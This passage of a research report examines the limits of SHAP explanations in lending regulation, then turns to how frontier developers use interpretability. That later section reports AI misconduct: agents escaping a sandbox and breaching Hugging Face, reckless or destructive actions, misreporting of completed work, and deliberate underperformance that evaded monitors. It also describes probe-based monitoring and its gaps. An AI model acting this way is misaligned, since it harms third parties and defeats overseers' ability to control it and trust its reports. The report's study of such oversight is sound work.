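Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found similar problems in a real data set. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes, using ten measurements from each of 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten, but conditional SHAP, calculated from the training data, gave non-zero credit to the other seven.

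Sundararajan and Najmi also showed that a tiny amount of noise in the data would make all ten attributions identical. Once each patient's measurements are unique, any one of them identifies the patient. Whichever measurement comes first in an ordering then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orderings gives every measurement an equal share. Smoothing the data reduces this sensitivity, but the amount of smoothing is another choice that affects the answer. They concluded that the variety of definitions made the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is a fair warning to anyone who cites the theorem as proof that a particular chart is the only correct one, but it is too strong as a statement about the mathematics, since they accept that the axioms still hold for whichever $v$ the analyst picks.

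Several years later, researchers still had not agreed on a definition or even on terminology. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to fill in removed features: random, conditional and interventional. Its "random" method corresponds to what Kumar and colleagues call "interventional", while its "interventional" method follows the causal structure of the data. Two banks could therefore both report "interventional SHAP values" but calculate them differently.

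### What users made of the output, 2019–2022

Even with an agreed definition, people still have to interpret SHAP's output. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which Weerts and others found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a model's predictions were correct. They also cite Kaur and colleagues (2020), who observed and surveyed data scientists using interpretability tools, including the SHAP software. Many participants misunderstood what the output represented but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

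Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists, who should find SHAP easier to read than most compliance officers or customers do. The result shows that by 2020 people were relying on SHAP for consequential decisions without understanding it well. It doesn't rule out that people can learn to read the charts, and the training that supervisors have since received may help.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

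The researchers then compared six methods, including Kernel SHAP and LIME, on four data sets and eight models. How much the methods disagreed varied widely. For a neural network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. On images divided into large patches, Kernel SHAP and LIME ranked the patches very similarly, with a correlation of about 0.9. Disagreement was generally worse on a data set of 1,000 German loan applicants, which had 20 features, than on a criminal-justice data set, which had seven.

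In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 or 25 people (the paper gives both numbers) pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Disagreement between LIME and SHAP does not by itself show that SHAP is wrong, because the two methods measure different things and can both be correct while ranking the features differently. But if a bank files only the SHAP chart, its examiner has no way to know that another reputable method would have put a different feature first.

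Krishna and colleagues also cite research showing that explanations can be made to look clean while the underlying decisions stay the same.

In the same year, FinRegLab, an American non-profit research centre, and researchers at Stanford published a partly favourable evaluation of commercial and open-source tools for explaining credit models. They concluded that some tools gave useful information even about complex models, but that no single tool was best for every task and that results depended on choosing and using the tools carefully. This supports using explanation tools in lending after testing them on the task in question, more than it supports adopting SHAP because it is customary.

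### Can SHAP predict the effect of a change?

An applicant who has been refused usually wants to know what would change the decision. Kumar and colleagues used a model with a single feature to show how SHAP can mislead about this:

$$f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$$

If $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the average prediction is 0. Someone with $x=1$ gets a prediction of 2, and because $x$ is the only feature, its SHAP value is the whole difference of 2. The prediction is already at its maximum, so any change in $x$ lowers it, though a reader who sees the large positive SHAP value may think that raising $x$ would raise the score. The model $g(x)=2x$ gives the same person the same prediction, average prediction and SHAP value, but raising $x$ does raise the score. The person therefore cannot tell from the SHAP value which of the two models they are dealing with.

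In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (first released in December 2022, final version 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that this problem is general. They treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test in which a user sees only the attributions and has to decide, for example, whether the model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. Sensitivity is the chance of concluding that the output falls when it does, and specificity is the chance of concluding that it rises when it does. If the user ignores the attributions and tosses a coin, the two add up to 1.

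Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for a rich enough class of models, no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing. The result applies to SHAP and to any other method with two properties: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction, and when the features don't interact, each feature's attribution depends on that feature alone. The two one-feature models suggest why the proof works. A model's behaviour far from the applicant affects the average prediction, and therefore the attribution, but not what would happen if the applicant made a small change.

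The theorem requires continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values. Some of the reference data must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of models must also be able to represent many piecewise linear functions, which reasonably complex neural networks can do. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a lender's linear scorecard.

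The theorem also concerns the worst case in the class, so it does not show that SHAP misleads about any particular bank's model. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this limit by showing that the methods can also fail on average, for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard data sets. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, so the problems do not arise only from complexity.

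The theorem undermines an inference that people had been relying on. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. In general, a zero attribution does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model many times with changed inputs.

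### How can an irrelevant feature come first?

In 2023, the computer scientists Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva used formal logic to criticize SHAP. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. In their first paper on the subject, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, they computed exact Shapley values for small classifiers and found that irrelevant features could outrank relevant ones. They also reported that the rankings from the SHAP software almost never matched the exact rankings, which is a separate problem of approximation.

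Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with four yes-or-no features. The classifier outputs 1 only when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. When all four features are 0, the output is 0. Switching any one of features 2, 3 and 4 would change the output. But as long as those three stay at 0, the output is 0 whatever the value of feature 1, so feature 1 is irrelevant to this prediction.

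Yet feature 1, which doesn't matter here, has the largest Shapley value in size. If all 16 combinations are equally likely, three of them produce a 1, so the average output is 3/16. All three have feature 1 at 0, so learning its value first doubles the average to 3/8. Learning it also raises the average when most other coalitions of features are already known, and its Shapley value is 0.1719. Features 2, 3 and 4 get −0.1198 each. The four values correctly add up to −0.1875, the difference between the output of 0 and the average of 3/16. Feature 1 gets a nonzero value because it matters for other combinations of features 2, 3 and 4, and the Shapley formula averages over those combinations.

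Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 1.90 per cent of the functions, an irrelevant feature had the largest Shapley value for at least one input. This happened in 1,664 of the 1,048,544 individual predictions, or about 0.16 per cent. Milder errors were much more common. An irrelevant feature outranked at least one relevant feature in about 10 per cent of the predictions, and at least once in 61.72 per cent of the functions.

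These frequencies do not apply to credit models. Most of the 65,534 functions look nothing like a model anyone would train, and the calculation assumes every combination of inputs is equally likely. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, later proved that misleading cases exist for any number of features above a very small minimum. The problem is therefore not confined to toy examples, but the proof gives no estimate of how often a bank would encounter it.

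A defender of SHAP can reasonably reply that Shapley values and logical relevance answer different questions, so they can differ without either being wrong. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes the choice of value function as a critical first step, after which the Shapley value is the unique solution to a set of reasonable axioms. The Shapley value then measures how much learning a feature changes the expected output, averaged over the orders in which the features could be revealed. This has one correct value for each feature, which is 0.1719 for feature 1. The same reply covers the two flags, because each pair of shares is correct for its own $v$.

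This defence of the formula is convincing. Marques-Silva and Huang go too far in calling Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed", unless everyone who uses them is asking about logical relevance. The defence helps a lender less, because it leaves the explanation to be justified by whoever chose the value function and whoever wrote the sentence under the chart. Huang and Marques-Silva note that no formal proof connects Shapley values to any specific property of an explanation. A lender who wants to tell an applicant "this is why we refused you" has to establish that connection separately.

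### Validation lag

Validation lag is the time between when people start relying on a method for a purpose and when it has been adequately tested for that purpose. This lag is hard to measure for SHAP because nobody recorded when a bank first relied on a SHAP chart. But reliance cannot have begun before May 2017, so counting from that date gives the maximum length of each lag.

| Purpose | Test and date | Time since May 2017 |
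|---|---|---|
| Finding the features a model uses | Sundararajan and Najmi, August 2019 | 2 years 3 months |
| Deciding whether a model is ready | Kaur and colleagues, 2020 | about 3 years |
| Giving a ranking that other methods confirm | Krishna and colleagues, February 2022 | 4 years 9 months |
| Predicting the effect of changing a feature | Bilodeau and colleagues, December 2022 | 5 years 7 months |
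| Ranking features by logical relevance | Huang and Marques-Silva, February 2023 | 5 years 9 months |

The fourth lag is shorter if a single counterexample counts as an adequate test, because Kumar and colleagues published one 2 years and 9 months after SHAP appeared, in February 2020. Whether it should count depends on the claim. One counterexample is enough to refute "a positive value always means that an increase helps", but it gives a bank little idea of how common the problem is.

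The delay in validating SHAP can explain why early users trusted it too much, but not why later users did. Most of the critical results had been public for at least two years by the time of the Bank of England's 2024 survey and the insurance supervisors' 2025 paper. Some readers knew of such problems, as the Financial Stability Institute's list of limits shows. For the rest, more testing would not have been enough unless the results reached the people who write guidance and approve models.

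SHAP failed when tested as a general guide to what would happen if an applicant changed one feature, except in special cases such as linear models. It is still a valid way to divide a prediction under a stated definition, and developers may have good uses for that. SHAP's value in a compliance file is largely untested. None of these studies measured whether examiners who read SHAP charts catch more faulty models than those who don't, or whether applicants who receive reasons based on SHAP are more likely to get a loan the next time.

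Explainability research has not been organised to fill gaps of this kind. Moshkovitz and colleagues, whose survey found practitioners unsure how to check an explanation, also analysed 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 77 per cent proposed a new method and 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, but 11 per cent included a user study and 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve.

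The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model did the counting, and the researchers checked only 25 of its answers by hand, agreeing with 22. The count also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, and it covers explainability methods of every kind. Even allowing generously for error, new methods outnumbered user studies several times over. A researcher who wanted to publish at these conferences had much more precedent for proposing an alternative to SHAP than for testing whether a loan officer could use it.

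## How does an explanation become a checkbox?

Banks often can't show that the SHAP charts they file are accurate, and supervisors often can't disprove them. If a supervisor accepts a chart anyway, it is a checkbox explanation, meaning one that satisfies a requirement by existing, whether or not anyone has shown it to be accurate. The term describes how people accept an explanation, so a checkbox explanation may be accurate, though nobody would have noticed an error.

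### From a vague rule to an expected format

The process starts with a rule that requires an explanation without specifying how accurate it must be. Legislators understandably write such rules because they are covering many technologies at once and researchers have no agreed measure of accuracy for them to include.

The firm then needs a tool, and the safest choice is one that always returns an answer. SHAP does this for any model it can query, even one that has learned nothing useful. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) compares a classifier trained on breast cancer data to 96 per cent accuracy with the same classifier trained on random labels. Their SHAP explanations were so similar that a reader could not tell from the charts which model had learned to recognise cancer. The values may still have been correct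 for both models, since a badly trained model still computes something. A method that sometimes reported "no short explanation exists" might be more informative, but it would sometimes leave the firm without an explanation to file.

Firms can also buy an explanation tool without learning much about it. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) looked at a product that the company Arthur AI advertised as offering "in-depth explainability". They found from its programming reference that it used LIME. Its documentation repeatedly mentioned explainability but didn't discuss LIME's advantages and disadvantages.

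Next, a reviewer checks the file. She can confirm that the chart exists, belongs to the right applicant and has values that add up. Exact SHAP values always add up, so that last check doesn't show that the lender chose a sensible comparison group or drew the right conclusion. Michael Power, who studies accounting, similarly argued in his 1997 book *The Audit Society* that auditors often examine an organisation's controls and records instead of the activity itself, because the records are easier to audit.

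Once a few reviewers have accepted a format, other firms have a reason to copy it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that when civil rights laws were vague about what compliance required, American employers responded by creating visible structures, such as anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures. Judges came to treat these structures as evidence of compliance, often without examining whether they worked, so employers helped decide what the law meant. The same could happen with explanations if compliance teams reuse whatever passed last time and official guidance then offers it as an example, as the insurance supervisors' paper did with SHAP.

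This process can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The evidence is stronger for some parts of it than for others. Anyone can read the vague rules and test how SHAP behaves, but the claim that SHAP becomes the expected answer once reviewers accept it rests mainly on the analogy with Edelman's employers. Testing that claim would require tracking what reviewers accepted and what other firms filed afterwards.

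### Two rules about explanations

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing "high-risk" systems be able to understand them, but it doesn't provide a way to test that understanding. These systems include those that assess creditworthiness. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reflects amendments up to 27 July 2026, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers "to correctly interpret" its output, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and override that output.

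A court could read the word "correctly" strictly, since an overseer can hardly interpret an output correctly using a false explanation. But Article 14 sets no accuracy threshold or test for explanations. A provider could argue that SHAP is an available tool and that it has trained the overseers to read it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists accuracy among the subjects of the neighbouring articles, but that requirement covers the AI system's own accuracy, and an accurate system can come with a misleading explanation. Chung and colleagues expected bodies created by the Act to work out more specific technical requirements, so later standards could close part of this gap.

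No lender has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed some of them shortly before then. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 14, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The National Law Review gives the new date for stand-alone systems, including credit assessment, as 2 December 2027. The leasing trade body Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products.

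American credit law is more demanding about accuracy. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It added in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that creditors "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations". The CFPB warned that this might not be possible with less interpretable models.

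Together, the two passages meant that a lender relying on post-hoc explanations had to be able to check them or use a different model. The footnote did not specify how to check them or how much error was acceptable, but it gave a reviewer grounds to ask for the validation as well as the chart.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, together with dozens of other documents. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), gave three reasons. The agency now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens. It was cutting back enforcement, so it had less need for guidance. It also did not think anyone's reliance on the documents justified keeping them. The agency called the withdrawals "not necessarily final".

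The CFPB did not specifically criticize the circular on algorithms when it withdrew it. It did complain that much of its past guidance conflicted with the statutes, and gave a 2023 opinion on fees as an example. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an American advocacy group that counts 67 withdrawn documents, therefore goes slightly too far in saying that the notice didn't question the content of any of them.

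Regulation B still requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal, because withdrawing the circular did not amend it. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The regulation's official interpretations, which the circular quoted, require the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a credit-scoring system may not leave out any principal reason. Appendix C still warns lenders against ticking the closest reason on a sample form if they did not use that factor, according to a copy that CustomsMobile last checked for updates on 24 August 2026.

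These requirements are specific enough to settle some of the arguments about SHAP. In the earlier example, the risk score uses only a missed payment, but conditional SHAP gives half the credit to an over-limit card. A refusal letter that cited the card would name a factor the lender never scored, so Regulation B appears to rule out this use of conditional SHAP, even though it doesn't mention SHAP. In the example with the duplicate "sent to collections" field, a lender that reported only the top reason, debt, might omit another principal reason, the arrears.

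The regulation still requires less than many applicants would want. A lender does not have to describe how or why a factor hurt the application, so it can write "past arrears" without saying whether clearing them would have changed the decision.

Lenders therefore still have a legal duty to give accurate reasons, but the CFPB no longer explicitly instructs them to validate the tool that produces those reasons. A lender may find it easier to overlook validation when no circular mentions it. The CFPB has also said it is reducing its own enforcement to what statutes require, although other federal and state regulators have overlapping powers.

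### Opposed interests

A lender may have a reason to prefer an uninformative explanation, because an applicant it has refused could use a revealing one to contest the decision. Bordt and colleagues call such settings adversarial and distinguish them from cooperative ones, such as that of developers debugging their own model, who want the most revealing explanation they can get.

Bordt and colleagues argue that many explanations fit each decision, and that the bank can influence which one the applicant receives. This makes the conflict matter more. The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the model and often the reference data. Regulators would struggle to object to any of these choices, because each usually has more than one reasonable option.

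Like Krishna and colleagues, they found that different methods could give markedly different explanations of the same prediction. Even with a single method, explanations could vary between models. On a diabetes data set, linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations of those matching predictions could still differ. A firm could therefore choose whichever of two similarly accurate models had the more convenient explanations.

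The choice of reference data can have an equally large effect. Take again the refused applicant with both high debt and past arrears. The model predicts a 44 per cent chance of default for this person and 4 per cent for anyone who does not have both. The lender could compare the applicant with all applicants, with those who also have high debt, or with those who also have past arrears. Suppose that half the people in each of the last two groups have the other feature too.

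| Comparison group | Average prediction | Credit to debt | Credit to arrears |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 14% | 15 points | 15 points |
| Applicants with high debt | 24% | 0 points | 20 points |
| Applicants with past arrears | 24% | 20 points | 0 points |

In the second row, everyone in the comparison group has high debt, so learning that this applicant has it doesn't change the prediction, and SHAP attributes the result entirely to the arrears. In the third row, everyone has arrears, so SHAP attributes the result entirely to the debt. Every SHAP value in the table is correct, and a lender could defend any of the comparison groups. A lender that suspected its records of arrears were unreliable could choose the third group and send a letter citing only the debt. A regulator could still catch this lender under Regulation B, because the model did score the arrears, but not under a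 rule that only required an explanation.

Counterfactual explanations don't remove the lender's discretion either. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in a data set of German loan applicants. All of them can be true of the model, but a lender could tell someone to change jobs when paying off a small debt would also have worked.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the explanations, which they consider useless once she can query the model. She needs that access even to check that the explanations relate to the model, and it lets her test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups in a data set she chooses.

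This conclusion goes a little too far. The examiner still has to decide what to test first, and a chart that shows a large weight on an applicant's postcode is a good place to start. A lender with something to hide would have avoided filing that chart, so she can take it much more seriously than a reassuring one, which the lender could have chosen because it was reassuring.

The experiments also show how much freedom lenders have, but they don't measure how often lenders abuse it. Lenders' interests rarely conflict completely with those of the people who receive the explanations. A bank loses money if its model misjudges risk, so its validators have a reason to want informative charts. The argument is strongest for letters to refused applicants and files that a bank prepares for an outside examiner, because a revealing explanation in either could lead to a complaint or a penalty.

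### Can a flawed explanation still help?

A defender of explanation requirements can reply that even an imperfect explanation leaves a record that someone can challenge. The CFPB's circular draws on court decisions and a Senate report to explain that refusal notices give lenders a reason to avoid discrimination, show applicants what to improve, and let them correct decisions based on wrong information.

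The last purpose doesn't require SHAP to divide the score perfectly among the factors. If a letter cites past arrears and the applicant has never missed a payment, she can dispute the record, and it hardly matters whether SHAP should have given the arrears 15 points or 20. The letter also commits the lender to a reason, which makes it harder for the lender to offer a different one later.

European consumer advocates hope for something similar from Article 86 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 86* page summarises it as a right to clear and meaningful explanations of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme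 on algorithms and society, acknowledges limits on the right but argues that it can still be useful. It is unclear how far the right currently applies, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed but Article 86 has not.

The reply works well when the lender has wrong information about the applicant, but less well when the information is right and the explanation of the model is misleading. The applicant with high debt and past arrears could receive any row of the table and find no false number to dispute. To show that the lender had chosen a convenient comparison group, she would need access to the model or to many other people's letters. Bordt and colleagues mention that applicants could pool their decisions and explanations, which might expose a lender that gave similar people conflicting reasons.

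The reply also assumes that the alternative is no explanation. If a reviewer would otherwise have tested the model directly or required a simpler one, accepting a flawed chart may leave applicants worse off. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022) studied EU non-discrimination law and concluded that post-hoc methods are useful in many cases but can't be the only guarantee that a model's outcomes are fair.

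### Has anyone been harmed?

None of the works discussed here contains a documented case of harm, which would need to identify a real decision, a reviewer who accepted an explanation without checking it, and someone who lost out because the explanation was wrong. Enforcement files and court records are the most likely places to find such a case, and they would need a separate search.

The closest measurement of harm comes from a 2021 fraud-detection study by Jesus and colleagues. According to Chung and colleagues, explanations from LIME, SHAP or a tool called TreeInterpreter made human analysts' decisions substantially less accurate. This is a reason to doubt that adding explanations improves human oversight. But the study didn't test what happens when a reviewer accepts explanations as proof of compliance.

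Other researchers have shown that a firm could use an explanation to hide harm. Actuarial researcher Fei Huang and statistician Giles Hooker describe a 2025 study of insurance pricing they did with a colleague, Xin. The study used partial dependence plots, a different tool from SHAP. To show the effect of age, the method sets every customer's age to the same value, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other ages. This creates some almost impossible customers, such as a young driver with decades of experience.

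The researchers altered a model's predictions for these near-impossible customers until the plot looked neutral on age, while predictions for real policyholders barely changed. A reviewer who relied on the plot would have approved a model that still treated people differently by age. Interventional SHAP also evaluates a model on unrealistic combinations of features, and Bordt and colleagues cite research that exploits this kind of weakness to manipulate explanations. These demonstrations by researchers do not establish that any insurer has done the same.

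The rest of the evidence consists of warnings. For *From Regulation to Interaction* (2025), Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci interviewed eight European experts in law, compliance and technology about the AI Act. Several worried that vague requirements would lead companies to adopt superficial explanations, and one said that tools like SHAP were too technical for most end users. The interviews ended in March 2025, so the experts were predicting how firms would respond to high-risk rules that still do not apply. The sample is also small and may overrepresent people with strong views, since only eight of the 50 candidates contacted took part.

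Harm from a checkbox explanation would be hard to detect even if it were common. The applicant sees a plausible reason and the reviewer sees a complete file, so neither has much cause to investigate. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that the harm is rare, but it doesn't support the claim that the harm is widespread either.

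## Where does interpretability already serve as evidence about frontier models?

Developers of frontier models already cite interpretability in their safety documents, but most of their evidence is still behavioural (they give a model tasks and record what it does). An interpretability result is exploratory if it helps researchers decide what to investigate next, supporting if it and other evidence back a published claim, and decisive if the developer would have acted differently without it.

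Anthropic and OpenAI published enough in 2026 to sort their main uses of interpretability this way. Most are exploratory or supporting. The closest to a decisive use is at OpenAI, where probes can start a process that pauses a training run. In the documents discussed here, neither company cites an interpretability result to explain a decision to release or withhold a model.

### System cards

A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's capabilities, tests and risks. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that it "experimented with" three interpretability methods as practical tools: sparse autoencoder features, the attribution graphs that circuit tracing produces, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The methods don't have to be very reliable for exploratory work like this. A misleading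 feature label wastes some of researchers' time, but they can usually discover the mistake by testing the model.

Interpretability served as supporting evidence in the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of the same model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, something behavioural tests can show. It also cited "interpretability analyses" as evidence that the model is aware these actions are transgressive while it takes them.

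The further claim is useful because a model that doesn't know the limits probably needs a different remedy from one that knows and ignores them. The claim is also more credible because it is unflattering to Anthropic, just as a lender's chart is more credible when it incriminates the lender. It could still be wrong, since a feature may respond only to the topic of wrongdoing.

Anthropic released the model and rated its alignment risk, the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions, as very low. The card's summary originally gave the risk as "low". On 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match a later section, not in response to new evidence. But someone who had read only the summary could not have worked out which rating was right.

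Anthropic also rates new models by comparing them with older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's rating of the model's alignment risk as "very low", but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. This rating is unchanged from two earlier models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 took Fable 5's very low risk as its starting point and reported no new concerning alignment properties. Comparisons save work, but if Anthropic's methods missed a problem in the older model, they could easily miss it in the new one.

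An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, finds some of the card's verdicts more confident than the methods justify, though it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Monitors that read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) miss any reasoning that it doesn't write down. The critique also argues that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and that the AI evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

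Interpretability could help detect unwritten reasoning and unstated recognition of tests, because it doesn't depend on the model's written output. The need is growing. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed awareness of being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. Counting these remarks gives only a lower limit on how often the model recognizes a test.

### Monitoring at OpenAI

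OpenAI uses interpretability for a narrower purpose, but more depends on it. In July 2026, some of its AI agents escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the monitoring the company was introducing.

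The first stage uses probes, called "activation classifiers", to check the model's internal activity at every token it generates. The probes pass potential concerns to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false positive.

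OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during evaluation or reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by receiving rewards. For GPT-6 Astra, Sol's successor, the requirement covers all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the whole system adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

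This is close to the triage that Barez and colleagues recommend, because the investigators can check each alarm against the record of what the model did. But if the later stages receive only what the probes pass on, activity that raises no alarm gets no further review, which amounts to a small absence claim that nothing in it needs attention. How safe it is to rely on that claim depends on how often the probes miss something and what other monitoring OpenAI has.

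Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports results that OpenAI published in October. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with the new safeguards in place. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the original incident. In September a model in training exploited a misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

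The September case is better evidence than the test on the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after that incident and its engineers knew what had happened when they ran the test. Neither result separates the probes' contribution from that of the later stages, and a list of incidents the system caught cannot show how many it missed.

### Safety cases and release decisions

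*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular deployment of a system would be safe enough. Early examples for frontier AI were hypothetical. In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for an imagined model that might, as far as its developers could tell, be able to cause a catastrophe or deliberately do badly on capability tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) still starts from theoretical sketches like these, and argues that AI researchers should learn from established safety assurance methods.

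OpenAI began to put the idea into practice in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL training run, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover RL training but not deployment.

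Under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, the documentation should cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring, according to 卜淑情's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Another member of the team writes a dissenting report looking for holes in the argument, and each senior reviewer can veto the training run. Activation probes would presumably belong under monitoring, which is meant to catch known types of misaligned behaviour. A claim that a model has no hidden objective would have to cover unknown types as well.

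OpenAI cited the models' behaviour to explain its two main release decisions that September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra names no interpretability method. It describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that OpenAI did so because the model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

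Interpretability may become more important in these decisions because the chain of thought is becoming less reliable as evidence. Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI noted that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, but concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to external release.

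### Outside assessors

The same month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations, including Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability. Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI to monitor training runs and debug unwanted behaviour by analysing the model's internals. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that this looks a lot like contract work. That is a reasonable description of the plan, which seems better suited to improving models than to giving outsiders an assessment of them.

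Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has an assignment closer to an audit. It will assess whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests can elicit it, whether models have attempted it inside OpenAI, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A finding that models have not attempted subversion would be an unusually broad absence claim, because it would cover everything the models have done in internal use. Six people will do the work over four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They have the right to explain publicly how the conditions limited their work, which should help readers judge a finding that nothing was wrong.

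The assessors will have much less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a safety researcher said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that Goodfire's terms include "deep access" but don't define it. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the criticism is easy to check against the announcement.

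The main uses compare as follows.

| Use | What it supports | Role | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles on Claude Opus 4.6 | Leads for further investigation | Exploratory | Only with access to the model's internals |
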